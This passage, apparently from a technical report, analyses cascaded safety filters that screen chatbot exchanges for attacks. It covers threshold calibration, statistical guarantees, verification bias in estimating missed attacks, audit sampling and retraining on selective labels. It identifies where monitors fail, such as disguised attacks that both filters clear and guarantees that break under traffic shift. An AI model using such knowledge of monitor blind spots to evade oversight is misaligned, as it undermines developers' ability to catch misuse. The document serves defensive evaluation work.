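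The change also affected which classifier looked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error under the final weights, but seven classifiers had lower error than Flash under the earlier ones. The probes' thresholds could be adjusted to suit the weights, but Flash had no threshold to adjust because it returned only a verdict, not a score. For the same reason, a developer can tune Google's cascade only through the probe's two thresholds.

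One simple way to choose these is to send prompts to the language model if their probe scores fall within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. The team developed a better method that lets the lower and upper thresholds move independently:

1. Let the language model decide every prompt in a labelled sample.
2. Calculate how much error would be added if the probe cleared the prompts with the lowest scores or flagged those with the highest scores.
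3. Hand prompts over to the probe from whichever end adds the least error per language-model call saved.

The choices at the two ends don't affect each other, so the method can quickly trace the best trade-off between cost and error. For some budgets, the best result requires choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, but achieving the lowest error never does.

On the test sets, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have given about 2.6%. Sending the most uncertain prompts instead brought the error below that of Flash alone, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right prompts. Sending more than the best share to Flash increased the error. The evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of its cost is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate, because the 95% confidence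 intervals overlap at most points on the cost curve and the team chose the best points using test data. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best point as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, but either would mean a large saving.

An upper threshold also uses up part of the false-alarm allowance before the second filter reads anything. The pipeline's false-positive rate becomes

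share of harmless exchanges flagged outright + share sent on × second filter's conditional rate

Prenatal screening for Down syndrome has used this rule. *Sequential combined test, second trimester maternal serum markers, and circulating fetal cells* describes a programme covering 24,408 pregnancies. Doctors offered women with a high-risk first result an invasive diagnostic test and sent the 11.9% with an intermediate risk for a second screening test. The false-positive rate was 0.37% after the first stage and 2.8% overall, so the second stage produced most of the false positives even though it tested only about an eighth of the women.

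In the example, the upper threshold described earlier would block 298 harmless exchanges, raising the pipeline's false-positive rate from 0.061% to 0.090%. To lower the rate to 0.05%, the second filter would have to flag only 1.6% of look-alikes, compared with 4.1% without the upper threshold.

### Choosing which exchanges are worth a second check

The second filter may also be wrong on inputs where the first is uncertain, so that uncertainty is not always a good reason to run the second. In April 2026, Pona and colleagues introduced Calibrate-Then-Delegate, which sends an input to the second filter when that filter is likely to improve the result. They tested it on high-stakes queries, which could lead to unsafe interactions, using a probe as the first filter and a language model as the second.

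Their delegation value is

v = expert's probability for the correct answer − probe's probability for the correct answer

In one test conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe confidently rated it low-stakes, while the expert correctly rated it high-stakes, so v was about +1. A method based on uncertainty would not have escalated it. The probe also correctly rated an MRI report low-stakes, but the expert got it wrong, so v was −0.95. The uncertainty method would have escalated the report and made the result worse.

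Calculating v requires the correct answer, which a live system doesn't have. The researchers therefore trained another small probe to predict v from the monitored model's activations. The system calls the expert when the prediction exceeds a threshold, which they chose as follows:

1. On one part of a held-out dataset, measure how often each of 100 candidate thresholds calls the expert and how well the resulting cascade performs. Discard any threshold that another beats on both cost and performance.
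2. On a separate part, test the remaining thresholds in order, starting with the one that calls the expert least. Each test asks whether the data rule out a true call rate above the budget. Stop at the first threshold that fails.
3. From the thresholds that passed, choose the one that performed best in the first step.

The statistical test leaves a safety margin. With a 35% budget and the roughly 555 inputs the team used for this step, a threshold passes only if it sends at most about 32% of them to the expert. The procedure then guarantees, with at least 90% probability over the random draw of calibration data, that the true call rate stays within the budget.

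The team compared Calibrate-Then-Delegate with an earlier method that always sends a fixed share of inputs to the expert, choosing those whose probe scores are closest to the middle of the batch. At a 35% budget with a strong expert, Calibrate-Then-Delegate improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and AUROC by 4.0 points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes input scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The advantage remained when both methods combined the scores in the same way, so better routing accounts for at least part of it.

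The gains were larger with a weak expert that was less accurate than the probe on average, at 6.6 points of accuracy and 4.4 points of AUROC. Even with a budget of 80%, the new method called this expert on only about 35% of inputs, because more calls no longer helped, while the earlier method used its whole budget. These gains came from rather rough predictions of v, whose rank correlation with the true values was 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one.

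The method can also guarantee accuracy while keeping expert calls low. In 500 random splits of the data, the team required at least 80% accuracy and allowed a 10% chance of failure. The certified cascade missed the accuracy target in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when thresholds were chosen only to meet the target on the calibration data. However, the certified cascade called the expert on 45% of inputs instead of 21%, and in a third of trials the method found no threshold it could certify.

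Accuracy is a poor target for a filter against rare attacks. In the example, a filter that cleared every input would be 99.9% accurate because only 0.1% of inputs are attacks. The same filter would be 50% accurate on the team's datasets, which contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs. A developer would need separate targets for false alarms and missed attacks.

### What a guarantee covers

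Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set separate targets of this kind. They choose the loosest threshold that keeps either false alarms or missed detections below a set limit. One version of their method keeps the error rate within the limit on average over possible calibration datasets, and the other does so for all but a chosen fraction of those datasets.

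For a limit ε on false alarms and n harmless calibration examples, the first version requires

(n × observed false-positive rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Certifying a pipeline at 0.05% therefore takes at least 1,999 harmless examples, even if the pipeline flags none of them. With an exact binomial bound, the second version would take about 4,600 for 90% confidence. A developer who already knows that the first filter escalates 3.16% of harmless exchanges could instead certify the second filter at 1.58% on escalated traffic. This would reduce the minimums to 63 and 145 escalated harmless examples, again assuming no false alarms.

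A guarantee about false alarms does not cover how many attacks a filter catches. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, false alarms stayed within their limits on both collections of harmful conversations. Detection was close to 100% on the collection the classifier had been trained for, but stayed below 80% on the other, where the researchers used Llama Guard, a general guard model.

Combining guarantees for separate stages requires an additional assumption. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, study language models that pick the best of several responses. Their first stage makes a shortlist that contains the response people prefer with a probability of at least 1 − α. The second picks from the shortlist when it is confident enough, with an error rate of at most ε when the preferred response is there. Multiplying the two gives an overall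 accuracy of at least

(1 − α) × (1 − ε)

or 81% if both error limits are 10%. But the first guarantee is an average over all questions, while the final claim covers only those on which the second stage is confident. The researchers therefore also have to assume that shortlists don't become less reliable as the second stage's confidence rises, and their tests supported this. A developer who certifies the whole cascade as one system doesn't need an assumption linking the stages.

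All these guarantees assume that calibration data and future traffic come from the same distribution. Pona and colleagues' results show how a budget could fail when the mix of traffic changes. With a strong expert and a 20% budget, their method stayed within the budget on average across all their data, but it sent the expert 31.8% of conversations from a collection about online harm and only 7.5% of those involving software tools. If traffic shifted entirely to conversations like those in the online harm collection, the same threshold would exceed the budget by more than half.

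New kinds of attack can invalidate a guarantee about missed attacks in the same way. In Majhi and colleagues' tests, the lightweight stage settled about 80% of prompts from familiar sources at close to its best accuracy. It also cleared some attacks from new sources with high confidence, and a guarantee based on the familiar prompts would not have covered those attacks.

### What to reset when one filter changes

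Suppose the developer in the example loosens the first filter so that it flags 5% of ordinary exchanges and 90% of look-alikes. The first filter now escalates 66,950 harmless exchanges instead of 31,580. If the second filter stays at its original setting, it flags 24 ordinary exchanges and 900 look-alikes. Its conditional false-positive rate falls from 1.93% to 1.38%, but the pipeline's false-positive rate rises from 0.061% to 0.093%.

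The second filter's rate falls because look-alikes now make up 27% of the harmless exchanges it receives, down from 38%. The pipeline's rate rises because more look-alikes in total reach the second filter. A developer who still aimed for the old conditional limit of 1.58% would think the system could refuse more harmless exchanges, even though it was already refusing almost twice as many as intended.

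The correct limit is now 0.05% / 6.70%, or 0.75%. To meet it, the second filter can flag at most 2.6% of look-alikes. The looser first filter also roughly doubles the second filter's workload.

Loosening the first filter could still be worthwhile. With the second filter at its original setting, loosening the first adds 315 false alarms and lets the pipeline catch at most 91 more attacks, the number it would gain if the first filter escalated every attack. By Google's weights, catching seven more attacks would justify the change. Under a fixed limit of 0.05%, the developer would first have to tighten the second filter and then check whether the pipeline still caught more attacks than before.

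The table lists what a developer needs to reset in a cascade that escalates flagged exchanges.

| Change | What to reset |
|---|---|
| First filter's threshold | The second filter's conditional limit and threshold, and any score correction fitted to escalated traffic |
| First filter replaced | Both thresholds, the score correction, and any weights that combine the two scores |
| Second filter's threshold | Nothing in the second filter's input, but the first threshold may no longer be the best match |
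| Second filter replaced | Its threshold and score correction, any combining weights, and possibly the first threshold |
| Different mix of traffic | Both thresholds, the score correction, and any guarantee |

Changing the second filter is usually easier than changing the first. The same exchanges still reach it, so the developer can run the new version on escalated exchanges that already have labels. After loosening the first filter, the developer needs labels for exchanges that the second filter never received before. Calibrate-Then-Delegate is an exception because its routing depends on how much the second filter is expected to help. A developer who replaces the second filter has to retrain the probe that predicts this benefit (v) and certify a new threshold.

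Replacing the chatbot can also require resetting the thresholds. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of the model it protects, so a new model needs a new probe. This may change both the escalated traffic and the combined scores, even if the second filter stays the same.

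## Estimating missed attacks when only flagged cases are checked

Choosing thresholds and correcting scores both require labelled exchanges, but reviewers usually label only those a filter has flagged. This causes verification bias, the error that arises when a test's result determines whether anyone checks the truth. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) reports that this bias usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, look too low. Missed attacks and correctly cleared harmless exchanges both go unchecked, so neither is counted.

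Suppose reviewers in the example label all 32,453 escalated exchanges and no others. They find 873 attacks, of which the second filter flagged 805, so sensitivity appears to be 92.2%. The pipeline actually catches 805 of 1,000 attacks, or 80.5%, because the first filter never escalated the other 127. Specificity appears to be 98.07%, but the pipeline actually clears 99.94% of harmless exchanges. The first filter flagged every labeled exchange, so its apparent sensitivity of 100% and specificity of zero are meaningless.

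Counting every unchecked exchange as harmless makes the specificity estimate almost exactly right, since 967,420 of the 967,547 unchecked exchanges are harmless. But it doesn't correct the sensitivity estimate, which stays at 92.2%.

Precision needs no correction if reviewers choose which cases to check based only on the filter's result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* gives this condition for predictive values in general. Reviewers who rely on user appeals don't meet it. If 20% of the harmless users refused by the pipeline appeal, but only 2% of the refused attackers do, reviewers will see 122 false alarms and 16 attacks. Precision will appear to be 12% instead of 57%.

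### A second test after a negative first

Selection and incomplete checking can distort the same number in opposite directions. In *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) modelled a trial in which women get an MRI scan after a normal mammogram. They assumed that mammography misses 31% of breast cancers, MRI misses 14%, and both miss 9%. They also assumed that any positive result leads to a biopsy, and that the biopsy is always right. Of the women with two negative results, 10% have an elective procedure, such as a preventive mastectomy, that reveals any cancer. The trial counts the rest as healthy.

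These parameters give MRI three different sensitivities:

- 86% on all cancers;
- 22 / 31 = 71% on the cancers that mammography missed;
- 22 / (22 + 0.1 × 9) = 96% as the trial would observe it.

Selection lowers the figure by 15 percentage points because the two tests tend to miss the same cancers. Incomplete checking raises it by 25 points because nine-tenths of the cancers that both tests miss are left out of the denominator. If the trial found about 40% of those cancers, the two errors would happen to cancel and the figure would be the correct 86%.

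A trial of MRI alone with the same follow-up would give 98%. Ringham and colleagues concluded from the small gap between 98% and 96% that the upward bias comes mainly from incomplete checking. That is correct for the net bias, but it makes selection look unimportant even though a trial with complete follow-up would give 71%.

The model's 9% is also questionable. It comes from a trial in which both tests missed 3 of 33 cancers, but every woman in that trial had a normal mammogram, so 9% is the share of mammography's misses that MRI also missed, not the share of all cancers that both tests miss. The percentages therefore show how the two errors interact but are poor estimates of MRI's accuracy. Cancers missed by both tests can be common. In another trial the paper cites, both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers, and the investigators found those 81 only because they had planned extra follow-up.

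A cascade that blocks flagged exchanges and passes on the rest has the same structure. In the example, the second filter's sensitivity is 89.6% on all attacks and 76.3% on those that get past the blocking filter. If the developer later learns of only a tenth of the 73 attacks that both filters miss, the 76.3% figure will appear to be 97%.

When the first filter instead passes on the exchanges it flags, selection and incomplete checking both raise the second filter's measured sensitivity. Selection raises it from 89.6% to 92.2%. If reviewers then check everything the second filter flags but only a tenth of what it clears, and count the unchecked exchanges as harmless, its sensitivity appears to be 99%.

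### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction. It uses the checked cases in each group to estimate how many attacks there are in the whole group. Let n₁ be the number of exchanges that a filter flags and n₀ the number it clears. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of attacks among the checked exchanges in each group. Then

sensitivity = n₁q₁ / (n₁q₁ + n₀q₀)

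specificity = n₀(1 − q₀) / (n₀(1 − q₀) + n₁(1 − q₁))

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those biopsies find cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those biopsies find cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 / 60, or 58%. Correcting for verification bias gives an estimated 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal scans. Sensitivity then falls to 67 / 117, or 57%, and specificity rises to 91%.

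The correction assumes that whether an exchange is checked depends only on recorded results, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Reviewers must be as likely to check an attack as a harmless exchange with the same filter result. Suppose instead that reviewers check ten cleared exchanges because outside researchers reported them, and five are attacks. The formula would put the share of attacks in all cleared traffic at half.

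Real data can show how much depends on this assumption. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analysed heart scans of 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom had the invasive test that settles whether they have coronary artery disease. Three methods gave these results:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Checked patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
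| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Model in which checking may depend on the disease itself | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The third method drops the assumption but needs a model of how doctors chose patients for the invasive test. A simpler alternative, which Zhou proposed, is to try a range of values for the ratio

k = P(checked | diseased, negative test) / P(checked | healthy, negative test)

and divide the odds of disease among the checked negatives by k. In the heart data, 5 of the 44 checked negatives had the disease, so the odds were 5 to 39. If doctors were twice as likely to check a diseased patient as a healthy one after a negative scan, the true odds would be 2.5 to 39. Sensitivity would then be about 90% instead of 82%, provided that doctors chose fairly among the positives. A developer who doesn't know why reviewers looked at particular cleared exchanges can at least report the estimate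 for several values of k.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity can depend on one or two cases. In the 500-patient example, it would be 100% if no cancers were found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 87% if one were found, and 77% if two were found. Cronin and Vickers point to a study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a self-collected HPV test; one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

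They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10%, mostly those with high test results. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in the middle 95% of runs, around a true value of 0.75. A study of 100 people, all checked, would be about as precise. Resampling the data didn't estimate this uncertainty reliably, because a dataset without missed cases cannot produce any when resampled. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 77% of runs.

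Day and colleagues applied the correction to a prostate cancer study with three screening tests. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted a suspicious area on his scan. The formula assigns his result to the other 220, so it estimates no cancers among them if his biopsy was clear and 220 if it was not. The corrected specificities are believable because the biopsied men had so many false alarms, but the corrected sensitivities depend on one man who was not chosen at random. The researchers recommend checking a random share of people with negative results.

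### When nobody checks the double negatives

If nobody checks the cases that every test clears, any estimate of how many were missed depends on an assumption. Bayesian methods state the assumption as a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible value before anyone sees the data. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) used results from 5,727 people who took two different stool tests for bowel cancer. Of the 367 who tested positive on at least one, 29 had cancer or a large polyp, but nobody examined the 5,360 who tested negative on both.

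The team tried several priors for each test's sensitivity. The priors differed mainly in the lowest sensitivity they allowed. The last column of the table follows from the 29 known cases.

| Lowest sensitivity allowed for each test | Estimated sensitivity of the pair | 95% interval | Implied missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 3% to 99% | 27 |
| 10% | 40% | 17% to 83% | 44 |
| 50% and 60% | 81% | 65% to 96% | 7 |
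| 80% | 95% | 86% to 99% | 2 |

The estimated specificity of the pair was 94% every time. The data determine the estimated false-alarm rate, but the estimate of missed cases depends largely on the prior. The researchers preferred the third row, which drew on expert opinion and earlier studies, but a developer has no comparable history for a new kind of attack.

Other methods make an assumption about how the tests' errors are related. Fanshawe and colleagues describe several that come from capture-recapture, a way of estimating an animal population from how often the same animals turn up in two catches. Suppose the example's developer runs both filters on all traffic and reviewers check everything that either one flags. They find 805 attacks that both filters flagged, 68 that only the first flagged and 91 that only the second flagged. Different assumptions give very different estimates for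 the attacks that neither flagged:

| Assumption | Attacks missed by both |
|---|---|
| The filters err independently on attacks | 8 |
| The odds ratio between their results is the same for attacks and harmless exchanges | 166 |
| A flag from the second filter multiplies the chance of a flag from the first by the same factor in both classes | More than 11,000 |
| True number in the example | 36 |

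The first estimate is 68 × 91 / 805, which is too low because both filters tend to miss disguised attacks. The second is too high because the filters' agreement is much stronger among harmless exchanges (odds ratio 22) than among attacks (odds ratio 4.7). Goodness of fit cannot identify the correct estimate. Liu and colleagues note that five models of this type fitted the same data equally well but gave different estimates.

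### Auditing the cleared traffic

Checking a random sample of cleared exchanges replaces these assumptions with data, but it takes many labels. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 from the 967,547 exchanges that were never escalated would contain about 1.3 of the 127 missed attacks. Each attack in the sample stands for 967,547 / 10,000, or about 97, in the cleared traffic. The estimate therefore jumps in steps of 97:

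| Attacks in the sample | Chance | Estimated missed attacks | Estimated pipeline sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 | 92.2% |
| 1 | 35% | 97 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 23% | 194 | 75.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 290 | 69.2% |

On average the estimate is right, but more than a quarter of such audits would find nothing and seem to confirm the biased figure of 92.2%. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, give an exact upper limit for that situation. They developed it for algorithms that search patient records for a disease, where doctors review every record the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. The limit is the largest number of missed cases, K, for which a clean sample is still reasonably likely:

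C(N − K, m) / C(N, m) ≥ 0.025

Here N is the number of cleared cases, m is the sample size, and C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m cases from N. In the example audit, K is 355. Finding no attacks among 10,000 cleared exchanges is therefore compatible with a pipeline sensitivity as low as 66%.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, explain why sensitivity is so much harder to measure than overall accuracy. If G is the true sensitivity, p is the base rate and w is the standard error that the developer will accept, a random sample of all traffic needs about

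G(1 − G) / (w² × p)

labels. For accuracy, the same formula applies without the p. Measuring the example's 80.5% with a standard error of five percentage points would take about 63 labels if every exchange were an attack, but 63,000 at a base rate of 0.1%. If reviewers have already labelled all the escalated exchanges, about 31,000 labels from the cleared traffic would be enough. A developer can collect these over several weeks, provided the traffic and the first filter don't change in the meantime.

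### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more missed attacks with the same effort if they concentrate on cleared exchanges with high scores. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each attack they find by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated missed attacks = sum of 1 / πᵢ over the attacks found

where πᵢ is the chance that exchange i entered the sample. An attack with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

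Suppose that 100 of the 127 missed attacks are among the 50,000 cleared exchanges with the highest first-filter scores, and the other 27 are among the remaining 917,547. Reviewers check 5,000 exchanges from each group. They find about 10 attacks in the high-scoring group, whereas a simple random sample of 10,000 cleared exchanges would include about one of that group's attacks. The standard error of the estimated total falls from 110 attacks with the simple random sample to 76 with the split sample.

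The improvement is modest because of the 27 attacks with low scores. In about 86% of these audits, reviewers would find none of them, and the estimated total would be around 100. In most of the others, they would find exactly one, which would count as 184 and raise the estimate to around 284. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, so the most efficient plan is to assign it about 6,900 of the 10,000 reviews, even though it contains few attacks. This reduces the standard error to 71.

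Skipping the low-scoring group would make the estimate look more precise but miss every attack in that group. With all 10,000 reviews in the high-scoring group, the standard error would be only 20, but the estimate would be 100 whether the low-scoring group contained 27 attacks or 2,700. A developer most needs to learn about the attacks that the first filter confidently scores as harmless, and sampling by that filter's score makes them the least likely to be found.

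Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe choosing each item with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Over a year, this sampling method produced samples with 6 to 11 times the share of violations found when sampling by views alone.

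The team also simulated sampling that depends more strongly on the risk score. Using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few rarely sampled items then had very large weights. In another simulation, a less accurate score left the estimate practically unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63%.

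A developer auditing cleared traffic should expect smaller gains than Pinterest's. In the simulations, most violating items had high risk scores. In a cascade, the first filter has already escalated the high-scoring attacks, so its score is less useful for separating the remaining attacks from harmless exchanges.

Tang and colleagues suggest testing whether the score is useful before relying on it. Reviewers first check a small random sample of cleared cases and use it to estimate how the misses are spread across bands of risk. They switch to weighted sampling only if they expect it to improve precision by a worthwhile amount, such as 10%. In simulations, this reduced the error when misses were concentrated in certain bands and made little difference otherwise. But the disease affected 5% to 20% of the simulated patients, while attacks make up 0.013% of the example's cleared traffic. A first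 sample of 2,000 would usually contain no attacks, so it couldn't show which bands they fall in.

Marchant and Rubinstein update the sampling probabilities after every batch of labels. Their method was the best or close to the best in six of seven tests, but it also needs a reasonable starting guess about where the rare cases are.

The second filter's output can supply that guess. In the example, running it on all the traffic the first filter cleared would flag 91 of the 127 missed attacks and 880 harmless exchanges. Running it on a random tenth of that traffic would give reviewers about 97 flags to check. They would find about 9 attacks, more than they would find in 60,000 randomly chosen exchanges. This takes considerable computing, about three times the second filter's normal workload for the same traffic. Reviewers could still find the 36 attacks that both filters miss, nearly all of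 them disguised, only by randomly sampling the traffic both cleared. Attacks written by hired testers can show that such gaps exist, but not how often real users exploit them.

### Mistakes by the reviewers

All these estimates treat the reviewers' labels as correct. Among rare attacks, even very careful reviewers can mislabel more harmless exchanges than there are attacks. If reviewers recognise a share r of attacks and wrongly label a share f of harmless exchanges as attacks, then, as Dobi and colleagues write,

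measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Checking only flagged exchanges makes the pipeline look too good, but a random audit can make it look far worse than it is if reviewers occasionally mislabel harmless exchanges. Suppose the reviewers in the example's audit recognise every attack but label one harmless exchange in 1,000 as an attack. Their random sample of 10,000 would then contain about 10 mislabelled exchanges and 1.3 real attacks. The developer would estimate 1,094 missed attacks instead of 127 and conclude that the pipeline catches 41% of attacks, when it catches 80.5%.

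If r and f are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction reverses the formula:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

The correction requires a very accurate value of f. With the true value of 0.1%, it gives the correct count of 127 missed attacks, but with 0.09% it gives 224, and with 0.11% it gives 30. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 exchanges already known to be harmless.

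Having a second reviewer check every apparent attack takes much less work, since the audit produces only about 11. If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, the second review would remove almost all the false attacks, but in practice both might misjudge the same look-alikes. Dobi and colleagues report that when their labelling model wrongly marks content as violating, the content is typically borderline. Before accepting an unusual estimate, Pinterest sends the cases that affect it most to specialists. Weighted sampling makes such checks more important, because one exchange wrongly labelled as an attack in the earlier audit's low-scoring group would add 184 attacks to the estimated total.

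Getting a second opinion only on cases that the first reviewer labelled as attacks cannot recover the attacks that reviewer judged harmless. In the example, 120 of the 127 missed attacks are disguised. If reviewers recognised all of the plain attacks but only half of the disguised ones, even a complete check of the cleared traffic would find only 67 of the 127.

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, which costs about 95% less than human review and makes much larger audits affordable. The company keeps this model separate from the ones that enforce its rules. In a cascade, that separation matters most for missed attacks, because a labelling model that resembles the second filter may miss the same disguised attacks. The audit would then count those attacks as harmless, no matter how many exchanges it covered.

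## Retraining filters on their own alerts

Reviewers' labels also determine what the next version of a filter learns. If a developer retrains a filter only on the exchanges it flagged, the old version's flags determine which examples the new version is trained on. The attacks the old version missed are absent from the training data or, worse, are labeled harmless. Card companies have the same problem, but their customers report much of the fraud that gets through.

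### Two sources of labels in card fraud

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system modelled on one in daily use at a payments company. The payment terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and a few simple rules block payments that are plainly fraudulent. The company authorises the rest, then scores them with handwritten rules and a statistical model. Investigators phone the cardholders with the riskiest payments and record which payments were fraudulent.

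Labels from investigators arrive quickly but are few. The team assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, while its 2013 data contained about 160,000 payments a day, about 300 of them fraudulent. Most other labels arrive later and by default. Cardholders dispute payments they don't recognise, and after a set period, such as a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

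The team trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, and averaged their estimates:

P(fraud) = ½ · P(fraud, alert model) + ½ · P(fraud, delayed-label model)

In practice a payment needs a high score from both models to rank among the day's riskiest. The team tested this on more than 75 million online payments, retraining every day and assuming delayed labels arrived after a week. The table gives the share of alerted payments that were fraudulent and, for 2014–2015, the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks all payments.

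| Labels used for training | Precision, 2013 | Precision, 2014–2015 | AUROC, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated alerts only | 73% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 50% | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 54% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Both, in two averaged models | 75% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Every payment of the past week | 58% | 63% | 0.96 |

The last row is an ideal that no company could achieve, since it assumes that investigators label every payment at once.

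Pooling did worse partly because the delayed labels far outnumbered the alerts. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, pooled 700 alerts with 16 days of delayed labels, or about 2.5 million payments. The pooled model was a random forest, and each of its decision trees learned from all the frauds and an equally large random sample of genuine payments. The average tree would therefore have seen fewer than one of the roughly 300 false alarms among the alerts, so the model had almost no chance to learn from these genuine payments that looked like fraud.

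Delayed labels are also out of date, because fraudsters and customers change their habits, but this is at most part of the explanation. The ideal model had a fresh label for every payment, and its alerts were still ten percentage points less precise in 2014–2015 than those of the model trained on alerts alone. The team's other explanation, that the two sets of labels pose different tasks, fits this result better. A model trained on alerts learns to separate fraud from payments that resemble it, rather than from ordinary shopping, as a model trained on delayed labels does.

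A cascade of safety filters divides the work in the same way. The second filter receives suspicious exchanges, so labels from escalated traffic suit it well. The first filter has to rank all exchanges, and the alert-only model was by far the worst at that.

The team also tried the standard correction for a selected sample, which gives more weight to training examples that had a low chance of selection. This reduced the alert model's precision from 73% to 68% on the later data and to 59% on the 2013 data. The payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be selected, so the correction gave less weight to the cases that mattered most for precise alerts. The correction worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500, a rule that did not depend on whether a payment was fraudulent.

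### When blocking hides the answer

An investigator who checks a payment learns whether it was fraudulent, but when a rule blocks a payment, no one finds out. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), of the travel site Booking.com, argue in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that a blocked transaction is only suspected fraud and should not count as labelled.

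*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes reusing past rejections as examples of fraud as common practice. The researchers tested the consequences on more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a series of models, moving forward a month each time. Every application that an earlier model had rejected counted as fraud in the data used to train the next model and set its threshold. The bank would have believed that it was rejecting 5% of legitimate applicants, but by the last round the real rate had roughly tripled, and for older applicants it was 30%.

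Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such labels go bad. If 1% of applications are fraudulent and a model rejects 5% of legitimate ones, it rejects about five legitimate applicants for every fraudster, even if it catches all the fraud. At least 83% of the new "fraud" labels are therefore wrong. Suppose that each model learns to reject everyone its predecessor would have rejected, plus 5% of the remaining legitimate applicants. The real false-positive rate of the nth model is then

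1 − 0.95ⁿ

or 19% for the fourth. The validation data still show 5%, because they count the earlier mistakes as fraud.

Pombal and colleagues tried two repairs. They set separate thresholds for older and younger applicants so that both groups appeared to have the same false-positive rate, but the real rates still drifted apart. They also discarded old training data, which seemed to narrow the gap between the apparent and real rates but widened the gap between the groups.

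In the example of one million exchanges, the pipeline refuses 805 attacks and 610 harmless exchanges. A developer who labelled every refusal an attack would be wrong 43% of the time. That error rate is lower than the bank's, but 600 of the 610 errors are look-alikes, so training on these labels would lead the next filter to treat look-alikes as attacks when it needs to learn to tell them apart.

AI developers can avoid most of this problem because misuse is usually visible in the text, and a reviewer can still read a refused request. A bank cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have committed fraud. Some uncertainty remains when the filter blocks a request before the chatbot answers, since the answer might have been harmless.

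Lenders have long used reject inference to deal with selective labels. They learn whether an applicant repays only if they accept the application, so they estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and add those estimates to the training data. In a simple version, a lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to predict the outcomes of rejected ones, and then fits a new model to both groups.

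The objection is that the outcomes added for rejected applicants are not new observations. If the lender accepted people only on the basis of recorded facts, and the same formula predicts repayment from those facts for accepted and rejected applicants, a correctly specified model doesn't need the rejected ones. If a loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression, rejected applicants may be worse risks than their files suggest, and the lender can't detect this from a model fitted to accepted applicants. Reject inference can help if its assumptions about rejected applicants are right, but the lender can check those assumptions only with outside information or by accepting some applicants it would normally reject.

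### What random investigations add

Even when every label is correct, a model can fail to learn if investigators check only its top-ranked cases. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study this in insurance. In their model, the chance that a claim is fraudulent depends on its features x₁ and x₂ through two unknown weights:

P(fraud) = g(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

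where g is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. After each investigation, the insurer updates its estimates of the weights and then chooses the next claim.

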